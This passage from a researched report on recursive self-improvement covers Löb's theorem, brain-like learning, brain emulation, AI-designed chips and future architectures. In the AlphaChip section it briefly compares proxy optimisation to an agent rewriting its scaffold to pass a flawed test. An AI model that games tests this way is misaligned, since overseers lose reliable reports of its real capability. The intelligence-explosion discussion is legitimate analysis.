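3. Suppose T also proves "if T proves φ, then φ". Combining this with step 2, T proves "if T proves ψ, then φ". But that is ψ.
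4. T has therefore proved ψ, and by step 2 it proves φ.

Now let φ be "0 = 1". A system that could prove its own soundness would prove that 0 = 1, and could then prove anything. So an agent whose reasoning is consistent can't use this argument to approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that the problem exists before any modification, since the agent can't affirm the soundness of its present reasoning. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds the same problem in the standard logics of knowledge and belief, and proposes two replacements that avoid it.

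Schmidhuber responds to worries about later generations by arguing that a proof in favour of one rewrite already covers all the rewrites that follow from it. That is correct if such a proof exists, but Fallenstein and Soares argue that Löb's theorem makes one very hard to find.

Simply giving the agent more trust also fails. For example, an agent might want someone to press a button but not care when. It reasons that if it waits, its successor will either press the button or prove that someone will press it later, so waiting is fine. The successor reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button.

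Researchers have found several partial ways around the obstacle:

- The agent can start with a strong system, T7, which can vouch for the slightly weaker T6, which can vouch for T5, and so on. Such an agent can rewrite itself only seven times, and a longer ladder only postpones the end.
- Fallenstein and Soares report a sequence of systems in which each can trust the next indefinitely, but only about claims that a computer can check up to any given time, such as "the AI does not destroy the world before time t".
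- The agent can reason with probabilities. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, build on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. They sketch proofs that certain agents would have no reason to modify themselves. One of these proofs relies on the agent's believing that its own decisions are good, an assumption that they themselves call bold and unjustifiable.

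None of this handles a successor more intelligent than its maker, which is the case that matters most for an intelligence explosion. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this case as a harder version of the problem.

Löb's theorem limits certainty about self-improvement but doesn't prevent self-improvement in general. Laboratories replace one model with a better one based on tests rather than proofs. Formal proof may still be useful for small pieces of ordinary code, such as the part of a scaffold that checks permissions, where a programmer can state exactly what the code must never do.

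### AIXI, an ideal that no computer can run

Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a formula for an agent with no limits on computation. The agent considers every computer program that could be producing its observations, halving a program's weight for each extra bit of length. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward across these weighted programs. No computer can evaluate the formula, because there are infinitely many programs and some never finish. Hutter's cut-down version considers only programs up to a fixed length and running time, but a length limit of 100 bits can still leave about 10^30 programs to consider for every action.

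Genewein and colleagues treat this theory, which they call Universal AI, as the endpoint of machine intelligence. The theory gives little guidance on how to reach that endpoint. AIXI already chooses perfectly by its own standard, so it has nothing to improve. The formula also places the agent outside the world it acts on, so nothing can alter its code.

### Byrnes's argument for a simple core

The human brain shows that general intelligence doesn't require infinite computation, and Steven Byrnes (2025) argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that it doesn't require a data centre either. Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, thinks large language models will never reach superintelligence. He expects that someone will eventually discover the brain's learning algorithm, or something like it, and that AI will then progress very quickly.

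Byrnes's evidence is the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It consists of about 100 million repeating units with broadly the same layered structure, and he believes they all run more or less the same learning algorithm, which starts with almost no knowledge. The instructions for the whole brain fit in a small genome, yet this design produced farming, science and rockets with hardly any change since our ancestors lived on the savannah. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that language models lack and make up for with vast amounts of computing and engineering.

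Several estimates follow, all of which he presents as guesses:

| Quantity | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|
| Hardware to train and run a human-level system | About one gaming graphics card |
| Training time, with the work spread over more chips | A couple of weeks |
| Research from the first impressive results to superintelligence | 0 to 30 person-years |
| Calendar time for that step | 0 to 2 years |
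| Time until human-level AI arrives | Probably 5 to 25 years |

The third row differs most from other forecasts. In *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which language models automate AI research, the same step takes millions of person-years. Byrnes attributes the difference to language models' imitation of human text, which quickly makes them useful but gives them little guidance beyond what people already know. A brain-like learner has to work things out for itself, so it would look unimpressive for a long time. Byrnes thinks little would stop it from going further once it could reach human understanding on its own.

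Recursive self-improvement is almost an afterthought in this story. Nick Bostrom wrote the speed of progress as a ratio:

rate of improvement = effort applied ÷ difficulty of improving

Most people who expect an intelligence explosion think that improving AI will get harder, but that AIs doing research will make the effort rise faster than the difficulty. Byrnes expects the difficulty to be low enough that human effort will suffice. He thinks that by the time an AI could do excellent research on itself, it would already be close to superintelligent, and its work would only shorten the remaining time, which would be short anyway.

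Such a system would still be unusually well placed to improve itself. Its learning algorithm would be short enough to read, even if what it had learned was as hard to interpret as any network's weights. It could add neurons, run faster or make itself more curious. If each new version really took two weeks to train, it could train 26 versions a year, compared with four for a laboratory whose training runs take three months.

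The obstacle is that nobody knows the algorithm. Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of theories about what the layers of the cortex do, but Byrnes himself says that the theories contradict one another and that the simulations supporting them are toy models.

Byrnes's hardware estimate is also on the low side. He says training would take a thousandth of the computation that language models needed in 2022. Google's PaLM, one of that year's largest models, took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so a thousandth is 2.5 × 10^21. At Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP per second, a brain performs about 6 × 10^23 FLOP in its first 20 years, about 250 times as much. The total comes close to Byrnes's figure only at the bottom of Carlsmith's range, 10^13 FLOP per second. The new algorithm would have to either need very little computation or be much more efficient than the brain.

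### How much data a child needs

The best evidence that a more efficient algorithm exists is that children learn language from far fewer words than language models do. A child hears roughly 100 million words by age 13. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, or roughly 27 trillion words, 270,000 times as many. The forum essay *AI self-improvement is possible* infers from this gap that people must use superior algorithms.

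The inference is reasonable, but a child takes in more than words. Yann LeCun, who helped develop modern neural networks, counts all the data that reaches the brain through the eyes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes a second. That comes to about 10^14 bytes, about the same amount as the text used to train a large language model, so by this measure the child isn't more efficient.

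LeCun's count probably overcorrects. Most of those bytes are redundant, since one moment looks much like the next, and children who are born blind still learn to talk and reason. Evolution may also have given the brain a head start that a randomly initialised network lacks. The true gap is somewhere between nothing and 270,000, and nobody has found a good way to estimate it more precisely. Children also do things with little data that exposure to language can't explain. Byrnes mentions the deaf children in Nicaragua who created a new language without a grammatical one to copy.

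The forum essay also suggests that people have such long childhoods because they are improving themselves, with simpler mental systems building more capable ones. It estimates that an AI could do the same in five minutes to a day. A reader replied that human childhood is slow for biological reasons, for instance because a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. Neither side offers a test, and I would put little weight on the estimate.

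### LeCun's alternative

LeCun instead concludes from his comparison that the problem is predicting words, and that a machine can learn how the world works only from richer data such as video. He left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded a company, AMI Labs, to build systems that learn this way.

LeCun's proposal centres on a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next if the system takes a given action. His networks turn each scene into a short summary and predict the next summary instead of every pixel of a video. The summary can leave out details that nobody can predict, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. To act, the system tries out sequences of actions in its world model and picks the one whose predicted result comes closest to its goal.

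Meta's V-JEPA 2, from 2025, is a working example on a small scale. After further training on about 62 hours of robot video, it could plan a robot arm's movements to pick up and place objects it had not seen before. But it doesn't yet show a child's efficiency, because it had first learned from more than a million hours of internet video, about 60 times as much as a four-year-old has seen.

LeCun and Byrnes agree that language models won't lead to human-level intelligence but disagree about what comes afterwards. LeCun expects years of gradual progress.

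### The case for gradual progress

The most detailed reply to Byrnes, from a commenter named Ryan on *Foom & Doom 1*, doesn't assume that language models will reach superintelligence. Ryan argues that any new algorithm will exist in a worse form first. An early version might need 1,000 times as much computing power as the brain, and developers would run it anyway on the huge clusters they had built for language models. He expects that someone would use one of those clusters to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. He estimates that the whole transition would take six months to a few years, with some chance of a decade.

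Another commenter argued that because natural selection keeps only changes that help immediately, the brain must consist of many separately useful parts, and engineers should be able to benefit from some of them before they have the rest. Byrnes answered that this is consistent with his claim. Parts of the algorithm may well be useful, but they will attract little attention as long as they do nothing that language models can't do. A third participant compared this to rebuilding a steam engine from its pieces. The copy may not run until the last piece is in, even though the original developed from cruder machines that all worked.

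Both sides cite the game of Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, went from about the level of the thousandth-best human player to somewhat above the best in 25 hours of training, using less than three times the computation. Ryan replies that this single run is misleading, and that going from skilled to strongly superhuman play would probably take 30 to 300 times the computation.

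Whether a factor of 30 to 300 is a lot depends on how much hardware the system already uses. Genewein and colleagues report that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. At that pace, a system that already fills the world's largest cluster would need two and a half to four years to get 30 to 300 times more computation. If the system runs on a single gaming card, a company could find 300 more cards in an afternoon. The dispute therefore depends on how efficient the new algorithm is when people first notice it, and there is no evidence about that yet. Gradual improvement seems the safer guess because most technologies start out inefficient, but this argument relies on analogy, as Byrnes's does.

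Estimates of how far software alone could go also vary. One estimate, in the discussion of *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom 2*, is that software could bring a 10- to 1,000-fold improvement before slow, expensive hardware becomes the limit, with a 100-fold gain over 6 to 12 months as the main concern. The discussion also includes a warning against arguing that brains are already close to the best possible design, since similar reasoning about chimpanzees would have ruled out human beings.

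### Emulated brains

The builders of a brain emulation would not need to understand intelligence. They would scan one person's brain, turn the scan into a model of every neuron and connection, and run the model on a computer. If the copy were good enough, it would remember that person's life and be able to do their job.

The computing power needed to emulate a brain depends on how much detail the emulation must capture, which nobody knows. *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) estimates the requirement for running a brain in real time at several levels of detail. The last column converts these estimates into numbers of current AI chips, assuming each chip performs 10^15 operations a second.

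| What the model tracks | FLOP per second | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 1 |
| Each neuron's spikes and each synapse's strength | 10^18 | 1,000 |
| Electrical currents in every part of each neuron | 10^22 | 10 million |
| Concentrations of chemicals in each part | 10^25 | 10 billion |
| Every individual molecule | 10^43 | 10^28 |

Most experts at the workshop behind the roadmap expected the answer to lie in the middle three rows. At a kilowatt per chip, one emulated person would then need between a megawatt, which a large office building might use, and 10,000 gigawatts, several times the world's electricity supply.

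Brain mapping is further behind than computing. The largest complete wiring diagrams of adult brains are of fruit flies. The FlyWire project published one in 2024 with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, and a human brain has around 600,000 times as many neurons. Nobody has yet mapped a whole mammal brain in this detail. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, with more than 500 million synapses. A similar map of a cubic millimetre of human cortex fills 1.4 million gigabytes, and the whole human brain is about 1.2 million times that volume.

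A wiring diagram is also not enough to emulate a brain. Biologists have had one since 1986 for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, but they still can't reproduce all of its behaviour. The diagram doesn't show how strong each connection is, or how chemicals that drift between neurons change their activity. When Francesco Randi and colleagues (2023) stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time, they found that the signals often spread differently from what they had expected based on the wiring.

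The fly results are more encouraging. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) gave every neuron in the FlyWire map the same simple firing rule, and the model correctly predicted which neurons respond to sugar and which trigger feeding. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected this model to a simulated body that walked, groomed itself and fed, although ready-made controllers generated much of the leg movement. The model's connections don't change with experience, so it can't learn. A human emulation with the same limitation could not form new memories or improve itself.

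### Fast to run, hard to redesign

The owners of a complete emulation could copy it from its first day, and could speed it up by adding or improving chips until communication between the chips became the limit. A thousand copies of an outstanding chip designer, each working 100 times as fast as the original, would change the industry even if none of them were cleverer than the original. Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues discussed emulations in their 2008 debate, to which Carl Shulman contributed a piece on emulation and hard takeoff, a very sudden rise in what AI can do.

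Emulated brains would be hard to make more intelligent, because their builders would have copied a brain without learning why it works. The builders would have a list of perhaps 10^15 connection strengths, with no explanation of what each one does. A brain-like learner has a short algorithm that someone can edit before training a new system. An emulation instead copies what such an algorithm produced over decades of growth and experience, so changing the rules by which brains grow wouldn't alter it. Most direct changes to the connections would do harm, because each connection has adjusted to the others.

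Some alterations to an emulated brain look feasible. An operator could reproduce the effect of a stimulant without its side effects, or add neurons to a region and see whether the emulation learns to use them. Testing alterations on copies would be slow by software standards, because effects on personality or judgement may take months to appear. But an emulation running at 100 times human speed would experience three months in less than a day.

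The research needed for brain emulation could also make emulation unnecessary. Before an emulation could learn, neuroscientists would have to work out the rules by which synapses change with experience. Anyone who knew those rules could build them into a new network and train it from scratch, without scanning a brain.

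## Chips designed by AI and alternatives to digital silicon

Whether a future AI is a language model, a brain-like learner or an emulated brain, it will probably run on chips, and chips take longer to change than any other layer. AI already helps design them. Researchers are also testing substrates that might replace digital silicon, including analog circuits, light and living neurons.

### From an idea to an installed chip

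| Step | What happens | Usual time | Can AI shorten it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Engineers decide what the chip will compute and how data will move through it | 3 to 12 months | Partly, by comparing options quickly |
| Circuit design | They describe the circuits in a specialised programming language | 6 to 12 months | Yes |
| Layout | Engineers and software place the circuits on the chip and wire them together | 3 to 9 months | Yes |
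| Verification | Engineers check the design for mistakes, mostly during the two steps above | 6 to 18 months | Yes, perhaps more than any other step |
| Manufacture | A factory makes, packages and tests the chips | 4 to 6 months | Very little |
| Installation | Builders put the chips into servers and the servers into data centres | Months to years | Very little |

The times for the first four steps are rough engineering estimates. Together these steps usually take two to three years for a high-performance chip, according to HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip To Bring The Heat*. They end with tape-out, when the company sends the finished design to the factory. The upper figure for manufacture, 26 weeks, comes from the Semiconductor Industry Association.

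Verification takes so long because nobody can patch a finished chip the way they patch a program. A serious mistake means paying for another manufacturing run and waiting months for it. Much of the work is running tests and tracing failures, which suits AI agents. Cadence, which sells chip-design software, claims that its agents cut a typical five-week round of verification to less than a day (Express Computer, *Cadence unveils fully autonomous virtual engineer for chip design, powered by NVIDIA*, 2026).

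### Why the factory sets a floor

A factory builds chips in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, machines coat the wafer, project a pattern onto it, etch the pattern and clean off the residue. An advanced chip needs around 80 patterned layers, and a factory typically spends a day to a day and a half on each, including time in queues. A wafer therefore takes 80 to 120 days, not counting packaging and testing. Each layer sits on the one below, so the factory has to make them in order. Extra machines let it make more wafers and shorten the queues, but each wafer still takes weeks or months.

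Manufacturing and installation times limit how much AI chip design can speed up the hardware loop, as Amdahl's law describes. Suppose design takes 30 months, manufacturing 6, and installation 6. If AI cuts design to 9 months, the total falls from 42 months to 21, so the loop runs twice as fast. Even if AI designs the chip instantly, the loop still takes 12 months.

Companies can release chips more often than this by working on several generations at once. But a chip designed before its predecessor is running can't benefit from the predecessor's extra computing power or from what engineers learn by using it.

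An FPGA is a chip whose connections engineers can reconfigure with software, often within hours. It is slower and less energy-efficient than a chip made for one purpose, so designers mostly use it to test circuits before manufacturing them.

### AlphaChip and the dispute over it

Google's AlphaChip was the first prominent attempt to hand part of this work to a neural network. It does macro placement, the part of layout that decides where the large blocks on a chip go, such as banks of memory. The network places the blocks one at a time on a grid and learns by reinforcement learning. Wiring up every attempt to measure its real quality would take too long, so the network trains on a quick substitute:

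cost = wire length + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

All three terms are scaled estimates, and lower is better. On one test processor, AlphaChip's values were 0.092, 0.509 and 0.829, for a cost of 0.761.

Google's researchers wrote in *Nature* in 2021 that AlphaChip produced layouts as good as or better than people's in under six hours. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) reports that Google then used 10 AlphaChip layouts in its TPU v5e AI chip, 15 in the TPU v5p and 25 in the next generation, Trillium, as well as 7 in a general-purpose processor.

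Outside researchers got much worse results with AlphaChip. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) compared it with human experts, a commercial tool and simulated annealing, a decades-old method that makes random changes and gradually stops accepting bad ones. Goldie and her co-authors objected that, in the first version of the study, the researchers had not trained the network on other chips beforehand, had used a twentieth as many processes to collect experience, had stopped training too early and had tested outdated kinds of chip.

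Cheng and colleagues repeated the work with Google's own pre-trained network, more computing power, twice as many training rounds and newer chip technology. The conclusion barely changed. These are their results for a four-core processor called BlackParrot, in an older technology:

| Method | Total wire length | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 33.2 metres | 21,507 CPU-hours |
| Simulated annealing | 28.9 metres | 896 CPU-hours |
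| Human expert | 25.9 metres | Under 12 hours of work |
| Cadence's commercial tool | 23.1 metres | 2.6 CPU-hours |

AlphaChip's layouts came closer to their timing targets than simulated annealing's in five of nine tests, but annealing's layouts had shorter wires in seven.

The substitute cost may be part of the problem. On BlackParrot, the human layout had a much worse cost than AlphaChip's (1.263 versus 0.970) but shorter wires and better timing. In a separate test of 30 good layouts, Cheng and colleagues found almost no relationship between the cost and the final timing. AlphaChip can therefore improve the substitute cost without improving the chip, much as an agent can rewrite its scaffold to pass a flawed test without becoming more capable.

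The dispute remains open. *Nature* investigated and upheld the paper in 2024, adding details of the method. But as of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no outsiders who had reproduced the results. Goldie and colleagues say that AlphaChip beat two commercial tools in a blind test inside Google in 2020, one by 13 wins to 4 and the other by 15 to 1, but that the tools' licences forbid publishing such comparisons. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told Communications of the ACM that nobody can say the claims are wrong, but that Google could have published results on public tests.

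Google's repeated use of the layouts is good evidence that they work, because a poor layout would be costly in a chip it makes in large numbers. It doesn't show that they are better than the best conventional tools would have produced. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) criticises AlphaChip for needing too many attempts to learn, and favours using human experts' layouts to learn what makes a placement good.

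### AI-designed parts in production chips

The best evidence from 2026 comes from Jalapeño, a chip that OpenAI designed with Broadcom to run language models. OpenAI began using its o3-mini model on the design in early 2025. In one case, a model redesigned a multiplier so that it took up 15% less space and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. Such changes shrank the circuits in the chip's vector unit by about 13% and in its matrix unit by about 10%, and the changes worked in the manufactured chips. Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon* gives an earlier figure of 8% for what seems to be the same vector unit.

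OpenAI has also worked on other companies' chips. It reports improving parts of AMD's main graphics processor by up to 14% on a combined measure of power, performance and area. AMD has included some of these changes in a design it sent for manufacture. These are OpenAI's figures, and a 14% gain in one part is a smaller gain for the whole chip. The gains are still notable because experienced engineers had already optimised the designs heavily.

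OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip took nine months from design to tape-out. It is unclear how much of that speed came from AI, partly because rumours of OpenAI's chip plans go back to 2023, as The Decoder's *OpenAI and Broadcom unveil "Jalapeño," a custom chip built for LLM inference* points out. Engineering samples were running in the laboratory by June 2026, and OpenAI planned large-scale installation for late that year. Even if work began only in early 2025, the whole process would take more than a year and a half, and design would take up less than half of that time. The Tech Portal's *OpenAI reveals its first in-house AI inference chip ‘Jalapeño’ developed with Broadcom* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Broadcom expect to install about 10 gigawatts of custom chips between 2026 and 2029.

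OpenAI's models have improved Jalapeño, a chip that runs them, creating a feedback loop through hardware. However, people chose the chip's overall architecture, and OpenAI still relies on Nvidia's chips for training. AlphaEvolve has also simplified a circuit for one of Google's AI chips.

Several companies want to automate more of the loop:

- Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, two of AlphaChip's creators, founded Ricursive Intelligence in 2025. It raised $300 million at a valuation of $4 billion in January 2026, according to its lawyers, Latham & Watkins (2026). Its stated aim is to close the loop between AI and the hardware that AI runs on.
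- Architect Labs says its AI turned two engineers' specification into an AI chip called Redwood in under two weeks. Redwood has only run on an FPGA. The company's AI also designed a general-purpose processor, Frostbite, which exists only in simulation.
- Verkor's agent produced a complete processor layout in 12 hours from a 219-word specification. In Kundu, *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch*, the result is roughly as fast as a cheap Intel processor from 2011, and nobody has manufactured it.

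Simulated results tend to be optimistic. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* reports that Frostbite did 4.59 times as much work per watt as a conventional design across 25 programs. The ratio was 6.02 on the 10 programs the AI had used to tune the design and 3.83 on the other 15. The clock speed also fell from 800 megahertz in an early estimate to 500 in the final layout.

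### Bentley's objection

Peter Bentley argues that recursive self-improvement requires control over hardware and real-world testing. He told Live Science that the hard part is building systems that can do the necessary research by themselves and overcome their dependence on human expertise and physical infrastructure. Chip-making lends his argument some support, because a manufacturer that refuses or lacks the capacity to make an AI's design can stop the hardware loop, however good the design is.

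The usual reply is that software gains alone could be large. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing power a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year, while better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 3 to 6 a year. Over five years, those rates compound to about an 8-fold gain from hardware and at least a 240-fold gain from algorithms, so an AI that improved only its software would miss the smaller gain.

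These rates don't show how fast software would improve if hardware stayed the same. Spending on computers grew about 2.5-fold a year over the same decade, so researchers could run more and larger experiments each year. Some of the progress in algorithms probably depended on those experiments. The reply refutes the claim that self-improvement is impossible without control over hardware, but it doesn't establish how far self-improvement could go through software alone.

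The need for real-world tests depends on the task. A computer can check a proof or time a program inside a data centre, but a robot has to try things out physically. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* explains why this is harder. Sensors can miss a failure, every trial takes time on a robot, and restoring the old software doesn't repair a broken object. A robot may also wear out its gripper while practising. None of the physical experiments the survey reviews has isolated a gain from recursion.

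### Alternatives to ordinary digital chips

Even with better designs, ordinary chips spend much of their time and energy moving weights from memory to the processor. Several other kinds of hardware avoid some of that movement or do the arithmetic differently.

**Neuromorphic chips** borrow features of the brain, such as keeping memory beside the circuits that compute or sending signals only when something changes. Intel's Hala Point, a 2024 system built from Loihi 2 chips, simulates 1.15 billion neurons on at most 2,600 watts. Steven Abreu and colleagues (2025) adapted a language model with 370 million weights to Loihi 2. They estimated that it would run up to three times as fast as a transformer on a small graphics processor, with half the energy. The two models had different designs, so some of the gain may not come from the chip.

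IBM's NorthPole chips store all of a model's weights in on-chip memory. In 2024 IBM ran a model with 3 billion weights on 16 NorthPole cards and reported about 73 times the energy efficiency of the GPU with the next lowest latency. That comparison favours NorthPole, because GPUs leave most of their capacity unused when run at very low latency. Loihi 2 and NorthPole are digital, so engineers can copy their weights exactly. Some other neuromorphic chips use analog neurons and need individual calibration.

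**Analog in-memory computing** stores each weight as the conductance of a tiny device, a measure of how easily current flows through it. The current through a device is the voltage multiplied by the conductance, and currents that flow into one wire add up. Suppose inputs of 0.2 and 0.1 volts are applied to devices with conductances of 10 and 30 microsiemens. The currents are 2 and 3 microamps, so the wire carries 5 microamps. The circuit has multiplied and added without fetching any weights. But if the second device's conductance drifts to 27 microsiemens, the wire carries 4.7 microamps and the result is wrong.

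Stefano Ambrogio and colleagues at IBM (2023) ran a speech-recognition network with 45 million weights on five such chips. It got about 9.3% of words wrong, compared with 7.5% for the digital version. The chip design reached 12.4 trillion operations per joule, about 12 times the roughly one trillion of a current AI chip. But digital chips have been catching up by using less precise numbers. Nvidia advertises a peak of about 9 trillion operations per joule for its B200 chip using four-bit numbers.

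**Photonic chips** calculate with light. The company Lightmatter reported in *Nature* in 2025 that its photonic processor could run standard networks for language, images and Atari games at close to normal accuracy. It performed 65.5 trillion operations a second on about 80 watts, or 0.8 trillion per joule, so it saved no energy compared with a current digital chip. Multiplying with light takes little energy, but converting signals between electronics and light takes a lot. Light is already useful for carrying data between chips.

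**Cultured neurons** are living cells grown on a grid of electrodes. Brett Kagan and colleagues (2022) connected about 800,000 human or mouse neurons to the video game Pong, and the cells' play improved within five minutes, though they remained poor players. At the brain's rate of energy use, that many neurons would need about a ten-thousandth of a watt, but the equipment that keeps them alive and reads their signals needs far more. Cortical Labs, which sells such devices, says a rack of 30 uses 850 to 1,000 watts, or around 30 watts per device. The cells survive for up to six months.

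| Substrate | Maturity | Measured energy saving | Can engineers copy learned weights exactly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital neuromorphic | Working research systems | From about 2-fold to 73-fold, in favourable comparisons | Yes |
| Analog in-memory | Laboratory chips running small networks | About 12-fold against a typical AI chip, less against low-precision ones | Only the intended values, not the device's actual state |
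| Photonic | Prototypes running standard networks | None yet for a complete general-purpose processor | Yes, if digital memory holds them, though results vary slightly |
| Cultured neurons | Simple laboratory tasks | None once life support counts | No |

### Exact copies or low power

An analog system loses the ability to be copied exactly only to the extent that it has learned to use the peculiarities of one device. Engineers trained IBM's speech network on digital computers and then wrote its weights to analog chips. They can write the same weights to another set of chips and get nearly the same behaviour. They can also keep training the digital version on pooled experience and then update all the analog copies.

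Further training on the device can recover some of the lost accuracy. Weier Wan and colleagues (2022) did this with an analog chip called NeuRRAM. They loaded the network onto the chip one layer at a time, measured each layer's output, and retrained the later layers to compensate. This raised accuracy on an image test by about two percentage points. The retrained weights suited that particular chip, so another chip would need its own adjustment.

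In 1996, Adrian Thompson used evolutionary search to configure a small corner of an FPGA, a chip meant to be digital, so that it could tell two tones apart. The best circuit relied on physical effects that the chip's designers never intended to be used. Some of its cells had no connection to the output, yet the circuit worked less well without them. When Thompson moved the configuration to another part of the same chip, its performance dropped, and evolution needed about 100 more generations to restore it.

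Hinton's mortal computation is the extreme case of this trade-off, where each machine's knowledge works only on that machine. Suppose a developer has enough power for 1,000 digital machines or 12,000 analog ones. The digital machines can pool what they learn, while the analog ones can only imitate one another. Analog hardware may still suit a hearing aid, which mostly has to adapt to one person. A developer trying to improve an AI's general abilities would probably do better to train it on digital chips and use analog ones, if they become reliable enough, to run the finished copies on less power.

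## What is known about the architecture of future systems

The leading AI systems of the next two years will almost certainly be neural networks, most of them transformers or close relatives. The first AGI will probably be a neural network too, but forecasters are split on whether it will be a transformer. There is hardly any evidence about the architecture of systems designed mainly by other AI.

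"A new architecture" can mean changes of different sizes. A laboratory could replace some of a transformer's attention layers, as several have already done. It could also replace the transformer with another kind of neural network, or stop using neural networks altogether. In many arguments about the future of AI, the evidence supports one of these changes but the conclusion is about another.

### The transformer's hold on the next two years

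The transformer took over quickly from the LSTM, a network that reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward. Google's researchers published the transformer design in June 2017, and by the end of 2018 another Google transformer, BERT, led many of the standard language tests. So two years can be long enough for a change of architecture. But that change took little computing. Google trained the larger version of BERT in four days on 64 chips, whereas a new architecture today has to match models that take months to train and whose design engineers have been refining for nine years.

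Hardware also favours the transformer. The 10 gigawatts of custom chips that OpenAI plans to install are fast at multiplying large matrices, so they suit any network that consists mostly of matrix multiplication. A design that needs half the arithmetic of a transformer but runs it at a third of the speed would take 1.5 times as long. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that research ideas often win because they fit the available hardware and software, not because they are better.

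Developers also have little reason to abandon an approach that still works. In July 2025, the best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics, was about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version in September 2026. OpenAI doesn't publish the full design of its models, so outsiders can only presume that Astra is some kind of transformer.

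Much of the recent gain seems to come from training rather than architecture. Genewein and colleagues report that the later stages of training, often reinforcement learning on artificial tasks, have begun to use at least as much computing power as pretraining.

### A bet that ends on 1 January 2027

Two machine-learning researchers, Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush, have a bet on whether a "Transformer-like" model will still have the best results on most language benchmarks when 2027 begins. Frankle bet that one will.

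Forecasters mostly expect Frankle to win, though with differing confidence. The forecast on Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024) was 98% in October 2025 (19 forecasters), up from 90% eight months earlier. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a play-money market, was at 64% in April 2026. One Manifold trader had stopped betting against transformers because he expected researchers to work on reinforcement learning instead of new architectures.

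The higher figure looks more plausible. Traders on a small play-money market gain little by correcting a price, and "Transformer-like" is a broad term that probably covers networks that already lack much of the original design.

### Networks that mix two kinds of attention

Fan and colleagues note that the Qwen3.5 models mix layers of full attention with layers of Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention. In the 27-billion-parameter version, 48 of the 64 layers use linear attention.

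A full-attention layer stores an entry for every token it has read and consults all of them for each new token. A Gated DeltaNet layer instead keeps tables of fixed size. For each new token, it computes a label k (a list of numbers scaled to length one) and some content v to store under that label. It then updates a table S:

new S = α S (I − β k kᵀ) + β v kᵀ

The part in brackets erases what the table held under label k, and the last term writes v in its place. I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing by itself. β sets how completely the layer overwrites the old content, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (entirely). α fades the whole table slightly to make room for new material. If α stays at 0.99, an entry keeps less than 1% of its strength after 500 tokens.

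The hybrid needs much less memory for long texts. For a text of 100,000 tokens, 64 layers of full attention would store 6.4 million entries. The hybrid's 16 layers of full attention store 1.6 million, and its other 48 layers store fixed-size tables. It keeps the 16 layers because a fixed-size table can't hold everything, and full attention can still find an exact detail, such as a phone number, from far back in the text.

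Some developers have moved back from hybrid architectures to full attention. The Chinese company MiniMax used a hybrid for its M1 model in 2025 but returned to full attention for M2 later that year, after finding that hybrids did worse at multi-step reasoning as models got larger.

*The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, a blog essay, argues that the transformer will have to be replaced because its worst properties are mathematical limits that engineering cannot remove. It cites a proof by Duman Keles and colleagues that the computation required for full attention must grow with the square of the text's length.

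That proof depends on the strong exponential time hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about how long computers need to solve certain logic problems. Genewein and colleagues mention that in 2026 AI systems produced candidate refutations of a weaker form of the conjecture. If either is correct, the strong form is also false, and the proof no longer supports its conclusion. Even if the conjecture is true, the proof applies only to full attention, and a hybrid can use less of that and still be closely related to the transformer.

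### How much past progress came from architecture

Whether to expect another change as big as the transformer depends partly on how much the transformer achieved. Genewein and colleagues credit most past gains in efficiency to many small changes. They cite Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023), *The Efficiency Spectrum of Large Language Models*, a survey of methods for choosing data and for designing, training and running networks efficiently, but a list of methods doesn't show how much each one contributed.

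Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, changed one component of a small transformer at a time and measured how much more computing power the model then needed to reach the same error. Most components made less than a twofold difference. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate estimates predicted that a modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, but the measured figure was 7.9.

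They then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, and the gap grew as the networks improved. To reach a fairly high error, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the transformer. To reach a lower error, it needed 29 times as much. Extending the curves to the training budgets of 2023 gives this breakdown:

| Change | Gain in efficiency at 2023 budgets | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
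| From the LSTM to the transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
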